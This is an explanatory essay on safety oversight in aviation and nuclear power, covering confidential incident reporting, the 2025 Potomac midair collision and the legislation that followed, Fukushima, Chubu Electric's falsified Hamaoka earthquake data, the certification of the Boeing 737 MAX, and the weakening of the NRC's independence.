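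About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. The crew reported it through United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Members of the NTSB later disagreed about whether the TWA crew or the controllers were more at fault, but the instruction could have misled other crews in the same way.

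### Confidential reports to NASA

In 1975 the FAA invited people in aviation to report hazards and promised not to punish most of those who admitted mistakes. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA paid NASA, which had no power over pilots, to receive the reports. This program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, opened in April 1976.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else involved in a flight can send a report. They write their names on a strip at the top of the form, and NASA detaches the strip and returns it to them. FAA rules prohibit the agency from using the reports to punish anyone, although NASA passes on reports about accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, the person can avoid a fine or suspension by producing the strip, but the FAA can still record the violation.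 To qualify, they must have reported within ten days, broken the rule inadvertently, and committed no other violation in the previous five years. A pilot who has just flown at the wrong altitude therefore has a selfish reason to report the mistake promptly.

Experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read the reports for NASA. They may phone the person who sent a report for more detail, and they then remove anything that could identify that person. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can correct it. Other reports go into a public database, research studies and a monthly newsletter. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who sent one.

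NASA cannot make anyone act on an alert. The reports are also a poor guide to how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary. If reports of an error double, pilots may be making it more often, or they may be reporting it more often after reading about it in the newsletter.

### Investigation without blame

Accident investigators also need people to tell them the truth. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can send representatives. Investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year.

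Courts and police can still pursue the people responsible, but they do so separately. American law, for example, bars lawyers from using the NTSB's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages. The arrangement encourages witnesses to talk and lets investigators criticise a regulator that has no control over them. Investigations can also be slow. Investigators were still working on the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, when a second MAX crashed the following March.

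The NTSB's recommendations are public, and the Department of Transportation has 90 days to reply to those it receives.

### Data from ordinary flights

Aircraft record their speed, so an airline can find out that an approach was slightly too fast even if the pilot didn't notice or preferred not to mention it. Airlines used to consult flight recorders mainly after accidents, but many now download data from routine flights and use software to find any that exceeded a limit. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins, an aviation researcher who suggests a similar effort for AI companies, describes how analysts can see that approaches to a particular runway are getting faster or less well aligned before anyone has a landing accident. Some British airlines began this work decades ago. Most large American airlines started in the 1990s or later, once the FAA had agreed to limit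 its use of the data for punishment.

Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year, 3 per cent of its approaches are unstable (too fast, too high or badly aligned), and one unstable approach in a million ends in a crash. The airline would expect such a crash only about once in 67 years, but it would have 15,000 unstable approaches a year. If new training cut that number to 10,000, managers could see the difference within weeks.

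The method works only if the smaller events lead to the larger one. If the new training removed the mildest unstable approaches and left the dangerous ones, the count would fall by a third with little effect on the risk of a crash.

### The joint safety team and its 83 per cent

Two American airliners crashed in the spring and summer of 1996, killing 340 people. A White House commission led by Vice President Al Gore then set a target of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years. To meet it, airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). According to Higgins, its members decided early that airlines would share safety data and not compete over safety.

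CAST first had groups of experts study reports of past accidents. They broke each accident into a sequence of events and listed measures that might have interrupted it. They then scored each measure on how likely it would have been to prevent the accident if it had worked perfectly, how confident they were that it would work in practice, and how likely the same problem was to arise again. Other groups considered cost and feasibility. CAST could then compare measures by how much of the total risk of death each would remove.

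The order matters because measures overlap. Suppose crashes into high ground account for 20 per cent of the risk. A warning device that prevents four-fifths of them would remove 16 percentage points. A training course that prevents half of them would remove 10 points if airlines introduced it alone, but only 2 if every aircraft already had the device. The course might still be worthwhile, but an airline that added the two separate figures would put the combined benefit at 26 points, when these crashes account for only 20.

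CAST reported that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, slightly more than its target. The improvement was real, but comparing two dates doesn't show how much of it CAST caused. Airlines were also replacing old aircraft with more reliable ones, and flying was becoming safer in other rich countries. Terrain-warning devices were among CAST's most valuable measures, but some airlines had started to install them after a crash in Colombia in 1995, and the FAA issued a rule in 2000 requiring them. The baseline also included 1996, a bad year, which makes later years look better.

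CAST's strongest claim concerns crashes into high ground, which almost disappeared among American airlines once their aircraft had the devices. Even there, CAST may just have helped get a known remedy adopted sooner, but that is still valuable because known remedies can go unused for a long time. After a crash near Buffalo in February 2009, American passenger airlines went almost sixteen years without an accident that killed more than one person.

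### When a lucky escape looks like success

Near misses can also make people less careful. In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published experiments in which people, including NASA staff, judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same doubtful decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and avoided failure only by luck in a third. People rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed.

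In a related experiment, participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover when bad weather might damage it. Those who knew that earlier missions had survived by luck were more willing to take the risk, although everyone had the same information about the odds. They seemed to know the probability but feel less threatened by it.

Participants in an experiment lose nothing if an imaginary rover breaks, so real managers may be more cautious. A near miss can also show that a safeguard works, as when two aircraft get too close and a cockpit alarm prompts the pilots to steer apart. The mistake is to credit a safeguard for an escape that depended on chance. In a later study of hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more precautions when the description of a near miss emphasised how close the damage had come.

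### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided beside Reagan National airport in Washington. All 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers in the helicopter died. The NTSB investigated for a year, and its chairwoman gave the Senate Commerce Committee its full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

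The helicopter was following a published route along the east bank of the Potomac that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. The route's maximum altitude there was 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the shoreline would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach, and closer if it strayed towards the middle of the river. The FAA had never designed the route to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart, but some Army pilots believed that the route did so. Investigators asked four of the regional airline's pilots about the helicopter routes, and three knew little or nothing about them.

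One controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, with up to 12 aircraft on his frequencies. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew that the jet was circling to land on runway 33. Only 5 to 7 per cent of northbound arrivals used that runway, and radio interference obscured the word "circling". The helicopter's instructor replied almost at once that he had the traffic in sight, and asked to keep clear of it by eye. Several aeroplanes were lined up to the south, visible as points of light, and the NTSB thinks he probably mistook one of them for the jet.

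Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller asked whether the helicopter crew could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at that moment and blocked the instruction. The helicopter was also higher than its crew believed, because its altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low. The aircraft collided at 278 feet. An alarm had warned the jet's pilots of traffic about 19 seconds earlier, but its designers had disabled its commands to climb or descend below 900 feet, where it would have given too many false alarms.

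Any of these faults might have been harmless on another night. Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that the NTSB's probable-cause finding focuses on what the FAA had done years earlier. The agency had placed the route too close to the approach, failed to review it, ignored advice to reduce the risk, and relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another.

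### What the records showed, and who had them

Investigators found several sets of records showing how often helicopters and aeroplanes came close to each other around the airport. Most of these records existed before the collision.

| Record | What it showed | Who could use it before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports, February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters | A national data-sharing programme; the FAA had limited access |
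| Cockpit collision alarms ordering a climb or descent, April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles | The same programme, which did not actively monitor them |
| An automatic FAA system for detecting risky traffic, October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 encounters a month within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | The FAA; the programme could obtain the data but did not monitor them |
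| Radar tracks on the two main helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet, 348 of them within 500 feet | The FAA, which had not used them to count close encounters |

The counts overlap and use different distances, so they cannot be added together. The wider ones also include many encounters in which pilots could see each other and had plenty of room. But 348 encounters within 500 feet are hard to dismiss. If about 350 of them had ended safely, the rule of three would only show that the chance of a collision was below about 1 in 117 per encounter. At five or six encounters a month, the collision rate could still have been as high as roughly one every two years.

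The FAA had most of the data but failed to recognise the danger. Its automatic system produced 874 reports of possible risk around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff classified none of them as a near mid-air collision, though pilots and controllers reported many close calls in the same years. Homendy explains that the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Two aircraft could pass very close together without breaking any if one pilot had agreed to stay clear of the other.

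The Army did not take part in the national programme, request the FAA's data or analyse recordings from its helicopters. Investigators examined 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of the route and found that about half had exceeded the route's altitude limit at some point. The regional airline studied alarms on its jets, often several months late, but had no access to the FAA's radar data. Many helicopter crews never learned that they had set off an alarm in an airliner, because their aircraft lacked the equipment. When investigators told one operator about these alarms, it changed its procedures.

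Staff in the airport's control tower had identified the place where the aircraft later collided as a trouble spot and proposed changes to the helicopter chart, but they met resistance elsewhere in the FAA. The agency's rules required it to review the chart every year, but it could not produce a record of any review. In 2023 the office that guides aircraft towards the airport asked to reduce arrivals per hour. A manager there told investigators that the request went no further because it was "too political".

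Busy controllers had learned to manage the traffic by letting pilots keep clear of other aircraft by eye. This worked so often that helicopter crews asked for permission to do it almost automatically, sometimes before they had seen the aircraft they had to avoid. The practice also kept flights on time. The NTSB cites both Vaughan and Rasmussen in describing this drift.

The warning was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. The FAA oversees many busy airports and had no standard definition of "too close", so it could not easily tell that this airport was unusual. The NTSB has asked it to adopt such a definition and publish a database of close encounters. But the tower staff had already identified the location, and the FAA could have acted on their proposal without comparing airports nationally. It removed that section of the route from its charts on 14 March 2025, 44 days after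 the collision.

### Equipment the NTSB had long recommended

Most aircraft in busy American airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position and speed. The companion equipment, ADS-B In, receives those broadcasts and shows pilots the traffic around them. According to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026), the NTSB has recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008, 17 years before the collision. Homendy has said the recommendation goes back more than 20 years. The FAA wrote in November 2024 that its existing requirements were adequate and that it would not pursue more. It was replying to recommendations that followed a fatal collision between two sightseeing aircraft in Alaska.

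About ten weeks later, neither crew over the Potomac benefited from ADS-B In. The jet had a working traffic display, but it relied on an older system that could not receive ADS-B broadcasts. The helicopter pilots had tablets that could show the broadcasts, but they were flying low wearing night-vision goggles and could not have heard an alert through their helmets. In NTSB simulations, ADS-B In could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The spoken alert would also have included the helicopter's direction, which the pilots otherwise had to look up on their display.

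The helicopter was not broadcasting its position either. According to the NTSB, the Army had exempted the flight from broadcasting, but the crew appear to have switched on the relevant mode, and a wrong transponder setting stopped it from working. The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* instead attributes the missing broadcast to security concerns. The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to this accident, because the jet had no equipment to receive it and controllers could still see the helicopter on radar.

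Senator Ted Cruz has claimed that the equipment would have saved 67 lives. That is likely but not certain, because the jet's pilots were busy and had been trained not to change course on a traffic warning alone. Forty extra seconds would still have given them a much better chance of spotting the helicopter.

### The bill in Congress

The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. It would require aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out to have ADS-B In as well by the end of 2031, and would narrow the military's exemptions. House leaders objected. AVweb's *Moran, Cruz Urge House Action on ROTOR Act* describes concern about the cost to owners of small aircraft. Roll Call's *Panels unveil aviation safety text as House sets vote on Senate bill* (2026) reports that the sponsors of a broader House bill feared it would stall if the Senate bill passed first.

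In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 for the Senate bill, one vote short of the two-thirds needed under a fast procedure. Almost all Democrats supported it, while 77 Republicans voted for it and 132 against. Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, warned that regular broadcasts would show adversaries where American bombers and fighters were going, AviationPros reported. His argument is serious for some military flights but weaker for routine helicopter training beside a civilian airport.

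The House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 to 10 in April. It covered controller training, helicopter routes and other matters that the Senate bill left out, but gave the FAA more freedom to decide what equipment to require. Homendy had called claims that the NTSB supported the first version "flat-out wrong", but after amendments she accepted that it addressed all 50 of the board's recommendations, according to AVweb's *House Set To Vote on ALERT Act Next Week*. The main pilots' union still objected. Both chambers agreed almost unanimously that a law was needed, but they did not settle on its wording over the summer.

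The Army's own investigation recommended receivers for all flights in heavily built-up areas and the use of ADS-B Out around Washington. The Army finished the report in May but published it only months later, after the victims' families had begun distributing it.

On 17 November 2026 Cruz and Senator Maria Cantwell announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft. Negotiators had not settled the rules for military aircraft, and AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* reports that they had no text yet. Within days, news emerged that the Army hoped to resume helicopter training near the airport in December. The FAA had suspended those flights in May 2025, after two airliners abandoned their landings because another Black Hawk came too close.

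Legislators and the NTSB protested. By early December the Army had postponed the flights and was aiming to resume them in January, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. The military provisions were still unresolved. If Congress does not pass a bill before its term ends in January 2027, legislators will have to start again.

Infobae's *El Ejército quiere retomar los entrenamientos de helicóptero sobre el aeropuerto Reagan* (2026) reports that 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations were still open in late November. An open recommendation may be partly complete, and some need years of engineering. The FAA has stopped controllers around the airport from relying on pilots' eyesight alone, which removed the most immediate danger without waiting for Congress. It had the power to do that before the collision, and the records to justify it. FAA managers were required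 to review the helicopter routes every year and could change them, but they left the route involved in place until after the collision, which killed 67 people.

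## What keeps a safety regulator independent, and what weakens it

Regulators often hesitate to use powers they already have, as the FAA did over the Potomac. When they close a route or a reactor, somebody loses money immediately and can complain to a minister or a member of Congress. Legislators try to make regulators independent so that officials can make these decisions despite such complaints.

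### The parts of independence

A safety regulator is independent if it can make a decision that costs the industry money or embarrasses the government without losing its funds, staff or leaders. Legislators usually begin by separating the regulator from the officials who promote the industry. They may also give it a budget that neither companies nor ministers can cut in retaliation, enough specialists to check a company's calculations, and leaders nobody can dismiss for an unwelcome decision.

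A regulator may have some of these protections without the others. American reactor owners pay fees that cover most of the NRC's budget, but Congress sets the total, so a company cannot punish an inspector by withholding its fee. Congress can still punish the agency by cutting its budget. Protection also has a drawback, because if nobody can dismiss officials, voters have no way to remove those who are slow or wrong.

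Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. It seldom requires bribery. Officials may hope to work for the companies later, or rely on them for information and gradually adopt their view of what is reasonable. Delegation is an open, legal arrangement in which a regulator authorises a company's own employees to do some of the regulator's checks. A regulator may also miss a fault because it has no inspector available to send.

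Hiring more inspectors helps an agency that has too few, but does little for one whose managers ignore what inspectors find. In practice, these causes of weak oversight overlap. When NRC staff let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running, they wanted to spare its owner expense, and the owner had also given them false information.

### Fukushima

Before 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry, so one who obstructed a reactor might later work for the people who had wanted it.

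In 2002 a government panel of seismologists warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the Japan Trench, off the country's north-east coast. It put the chance for any one stretch at about 6 per cent in 30 years, or 1 in 500 a year. In 2008 engineers working for the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) applied the panel's assumptions to the Fukushima Daiichi plant and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. TEPCO had designed the plant's defences for 5.7 metres, and the main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. If such a wave would cause core damage, the yearly chance of core damage from this hazard alone was about 20 times the American benchmark of 1 in 10,000.

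TEPCO's executives asked a civil engineering society to study the question further and built nothing in the meantime. The company gave the regulator the estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down.

The executives had some reason to doubt the calculation, since seismologists disagreed about the panel's warning. Japanese courts acquitted them of criminal negligence. The Supreme Court upheld the last acquittals in March 2025, finding that the estimate had not been reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant. But TEPCO could have made its backup generator rooms watertight for far less than a shutdown or a new sea wall would have cost.

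The Japanese parliament appointed its own commission on the Fukushima accident, which reported in 2012. In the summary reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, the commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It traced the root causes to organisations and rules rather than to the competence of any individual. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote that the disaster "could and should have been foreseen and prevented", according to IBTimes UK's *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds*.

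The commission found that the regulator and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. The regulator did not order TEPCO to act. In the 1990s, another government safety body had asked power companies to explain why it did not need to plan for a long blackout. Officials already knew of the danger and had let the industry decide how much it mattered, so more inspectors would not have solved the problem.

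Japan abolished the agency in 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which sits under the environment ministry. Parliament must approve its five commissioners, who serve fixed terms, and the law restricts the return of staff to ministries that promote nuclear power. Existing reactors must meet the NRA's new standards before they can restart. Many of its first employees came from the old agency, so the reorganisation did not guarantee that they would behave differently. Better evidence of the NRA's independence came in November 2024, when it refused a restart for the first time. The owner of the reactor, at Tsuruga, could not rule out an active fault underneath it.

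### The earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant is on the coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in an area where seismologists expect a great earthquake along the Nankai Trough. The company shut the plant at the government's request in 2011 and applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors. To judge whether the reactors were strong enough, the NRA needed a figure for the most severe shaking the site might experience. It broadly approved Chubu's figure in September 2023, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026).

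Chubu had manipulated the data behind it. The company told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of simulated seismic waves and used the one closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that employees instead chose the wave they wanted first, then picked 19 others that made it look average. A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found improper practices in at least 208.

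Checking the submitted data would not have revealed this. Suppose many simulated waves had an average strength of 1,000 units. An employee could choose a wave of 850 and then find 19 others scattered evenly around 850. The NRA could recalculate the average of all 20 and confirm that the chosen wave was the closest to it. The NRA needed the discarded simulations, or someone who knew about them, to discover the trick.

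In February 2025 a whistleblower contacted the NRA. Its staff interviewed the whistleblower and met Chubu several times, and the company admitted the misconduct that December. The NRA then suspended its review. In January 2026 its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, announced that it would scrap its work so far, including data it had already approved, and called the fabrication "a serious challenge to safety regulation", AP (2026) reported. The NRA took ten months to get the admission, but the reactors were shut, so the delay put nobody in danger.

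The committee found that the falsification at Chubu began by about 2012 and that senior managers dismissed warnings from whistleblowers inside the company in 2019 and 2021 (World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units*, 2026). Satoru Katsuno, then the president, knew of the decision not to answer the first warning (Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Execs Rapped Officials over N-Plant Screening Delay*). The committee did not directly link him or his successor to the manipulation. But top managers had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the permit, which may have pushed its members into wrongdoing (ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data*, 2026).

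The president and chairman resigned in September 2026, and Chubu withdrew its applications, though it plans to apply again. The company expected a special loss of 380 billion yen (*Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026)). The personal penalties were much smaller. Chubu asked Katsuno to voluntarily return half of six months' pay and required a former head of nuclear civil engineering to give up half of two years' salary (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026)).

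Once the NRA knew what Chubu had done, it behaved very differently from its predecessor and stopped the review, even though the government wanted more reactors running. But its independence had not helped it find the fraud. It depended on the company for its data, and without the whistleblower it might have approved the restart of two reactors based on a false earthquake estimate.

### How Boeing came to certify the 737 MAX

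American law lets the FAA authorise manufacturers' employees to act on its behalf. At Boeing, the company pays these employees, but they legally represent the FAA when they approve a test or a design change. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* defends the arrangement on the grounds that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. If the FAA checked everything itself, it would need far more staff or take much longer to approve aircraft.

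The 737 MAX was an old aircraft design updated with larger engines. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically in response to a single sensor. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the tail but did not fully explain the change to FAA engineers who had considered the weaker version. By the time it certified the aircraft in 2017, the FAA had handed Boeing most of the certification work, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

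In a 2016 Boeing survey of its authorised employees, which a House committee later published, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing also admitted, in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury acquitted the only one charged. The FAA had therefore delegated too much and received misleading information about the work it kept.

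A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down. The FAA told pilots how to respond if the nose kept dropping, and Boeing began to change the software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, or one every two or three years. The aircraft kept flying, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after China and the European Union had done so.

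The estimate of 15 accidents covered decades of flying by a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. The risk over a few months was much smaller, partly because airlines then had only about 350. If each aircraft flies for 25 years, the estimate works out to one accident per 8,000 aircraft-years, or about a 2 per cent chance of an accident among 350 aircraft in five months. Officials who believed the estimate could think it reasonable to wait for the new software.

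The FAA had good reason, however, to doubt the estimate of one accident per 8,000 aircraft-years. The 737 MAX fleet had completed fewer than 500 aircraft-years when the Lion Air flight crashed. If the estimate was right, the chance of an accident that early was at most about 6 per cent. One crash is not enough to establish a rate, but the FAA should have asked whether its analysts had been too optimistic about how pilots would respond.

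### What Boeing has regained

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems. The FAA can still delegate approval of these systems, but it must first examine the assumptions behind them, including how pilots will react. It must also approve the manufacturers' employees who act for it, and the law prohibits managers from interfering with them.

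The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. According to View from the Wing, FAA officials tried to return this authority to Boeing in August 2023, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria and, for the 787, had relied on only three inspections. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, which ended the attempt.

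The next attempt was more careful. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reports that it compared eight months of results, found similar production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, and let Boeing issue all of them for both aircraft from 20 July 2026. The FAA still inspects the production lines. In May 2025 it had also given Boeing a three-year renewal of its general authority to act on the FAA's behalf.

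Comparing alternate weeks is a much better test than three inspections, though Boeing's staff knew the FAA was watching. The comparison also covered only the final check on finished aircraft. The two aircraft that crashed had matched their approved design, which was itself faulty. Boeing still cannot approve the design of the new MAX 7 or MAX 10 by itself, so how well the FAA reviews those models will be better evidence of whether the 2020 law has worked.

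### The American nuclear regulator before 2025

The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Congress split it in 1974, giving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy. Five commissioners run the NRC. They serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three can belong to one party, and under the law the president could dismiss one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct.

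These protections did not determine how strict the NRC would be. After Fukushima, it ordered American plants to buy portable pumps and generators for use if a disaster cut off their power, and to reassess the floods and earthquakes they might face. The reassessments showed that many plants could face worse floods than their designers had assumed. NRC staff drafted a rule that would have required each plant to protect its emergency equipment against the reassessed hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement.

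The majority argued that the earlier orders had already made the plants safe enough and that the NRC could still act on individual plants. The minority thought it made no sense to recalculate the hazard and then let plants protect their equipment only against the old estimate. The vote is weak evidence of regulatory capture, though some critics see it that way, because NRC rules require the agency to justify the cost of new demands on existing plants. Commissioners who took that duty seriously could have voted the same way without favouring the industry.

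### The changes of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. It also called for staff cuts and a review of the agency's radiation limits. A February order had already required independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House for review.

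In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the NRC, without giving a legal cause. A year later, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president may remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who exercise the president's power are accountable to voters only if the president can dismiss them. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed the NRC among the bodies that would lose their independence (Clark, Cheuk and Farah's *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (2026)). The ruling did not directly concern the NRC, but it exempted only agencies that exercise no executive power (National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026)), and the NRC is unlikely to qualify because it issues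 licences and enforces rules.

The NRC has also lost many of its staff. *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026 by Congress's auditor, the GAO, reports a net loss of about 500 people between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), which favours the changes, cites the audit as showing that employment fell from 2,957 to 2,477, with about 740 people leaving and 270 joining. The net loss is 16 per cent, but the number who left equals a quarter of the original workforce, which better indicates how much experience the agency lost.

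In 2024 Congress gave the NRC powers to hire people directly and pay them more. By July 2026 the NRC had used neither power, though it had awarded $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) had already described the agency's trouble hiring and keeping the staff it needed to license new types of reactor.

By early July 2026 the NRC had proposed a 553-page rule to overhaul reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the rule as possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation. In October the NRC finished a narrower rule that lets companies reuse test data and analysis from reactors built under Department of Energy and Department of Defense programmes. Critics fear this rule could bypass civilian oversight, partly because some military data may be classified. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial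 reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the NRC replied that applicants must meet the same requirements as before and that it will still review each design independently. It added a passage to the rule to make this explicit.

### Two readings of the changes

Reformers argue that slow licensing can also reduce safety. Some newer reactors can cool themselves for days without pumps or outside power, and a utility that cannot build one may keep an older plant running or burn more coal. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says that rising demand for electricity requires regulators to act more quickly (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). In September the agency approved construction of a small reactor, the BWRX-300, after a 14-month review. The review finished four months ahead of schedule, and the agency had once expected such reviews to take 36 months.

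Freedom Bunker adds that the NRC did not get faster as it grew. The agency expanded to about 4,000 people by 2010 because it expected many applications, but it took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Most of the other projects failed.

This history only partly supports the reformers. Vogtle's owners received their licence in 2012, but the second of the two reactors did not enter service until 2024. Construction therefore took three times as long as licensing, and the cost of construction deterred other buyers. The BWRX-300 was also a favourable case, because Canada's regulator had already reviewed the design and worked with the NRC on it.

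Critics worry that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is losing staff and that the president can dismiss its commissioners. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced staff and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions in 2027. The president wants reactors built quickly, so a commissioner who votes to delay one now has to consider that the president may dismiss him.

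However, the auditors reported that most of the people they interviewed, inside and outside the agency, were not concerned about its ability to ensure safety. The NRC itself dismissed only four of those who left, so the departures were not a purge, but the agency loses as much knowledge when an engineer retires early as when it dismisses one.

### What evidence would tell them apart

The accident record will not settle the dispute soon, because American reactors could well go a decade without an accident even if the changes made core damage ten times as likely.

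The speed of a review also doesn't show whether a regulator has weakened, because a regulator can finish sooner by dropping redundant paperwork or by no longer asking difficult questions. Better evidence would include what reviewers asked about the BWRX-300 reactor, which answers changed the design, and whether builders or inspectors later find faults that the review should have caught. If reviews became shorter and serious faults stayed as rare as before, the reformers would have a strong case.

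A more direct test would be to give reviewers old applications in which an outside panel had planted errors. If experienced teams used to find an average of 45 out of 50 such errors and the present teams found 35, the difference would be too large to blame on chance, and the NRC could measure it within months. Reviewers might try harder if they knew about the test, so the panel would have to mix the altered files with ordinary work.

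Evidence of a regulator's independence would have to come from decisions that powerful people disliked. The NRC has a formal procedure for staff who disagree with a decision on safety grounds, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* treats it as one of five areas for reform. An outside body could compare how often managers overruled such objections before and after 2025, and whether the staff who raised them kept their jobs. Fewer objections would prove little, since staff might have had fewer concerns or been more afraid to raise them. It would be more informative if the NRC rejected or delayed a reactor that the White House favoured and every commissioner who voted to do so stayed in office.

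## How the nuclear industry inspects itself

American reactors are inspected both by the NRC and by the companies that run them. In a practice called industry peer review, the companies send experts into one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund. Many of these inspectors help run a reactor elsewhere, so managers who get a bad report can hardly claim that the inspectors don't understand reactors. But an inspector whose own plant is due for a visit next year may be tempted to be lenient.

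### Three Mile Island and the warning from Ohio

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, letting cooling water escape, and operators misled by its indicator light cut back the emergency supply. Nobody closed a backup valve for more than two hours. About half the fuel melted, but little radiation escaped from the plant.

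A valve of the same kind had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where workers later found the hole in the reactor lid. The operators there also reduced the emergency water. But the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the fuel survived. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, realised that the same mistake at full power could leave the fuel uncovered. In February 1978 he urged the company to tell its customers to keep the emergency water running. His recommendation got lost in internal correspondence, and nobody had told the operators at Three Mile Island by the time of the accident 13 months later.

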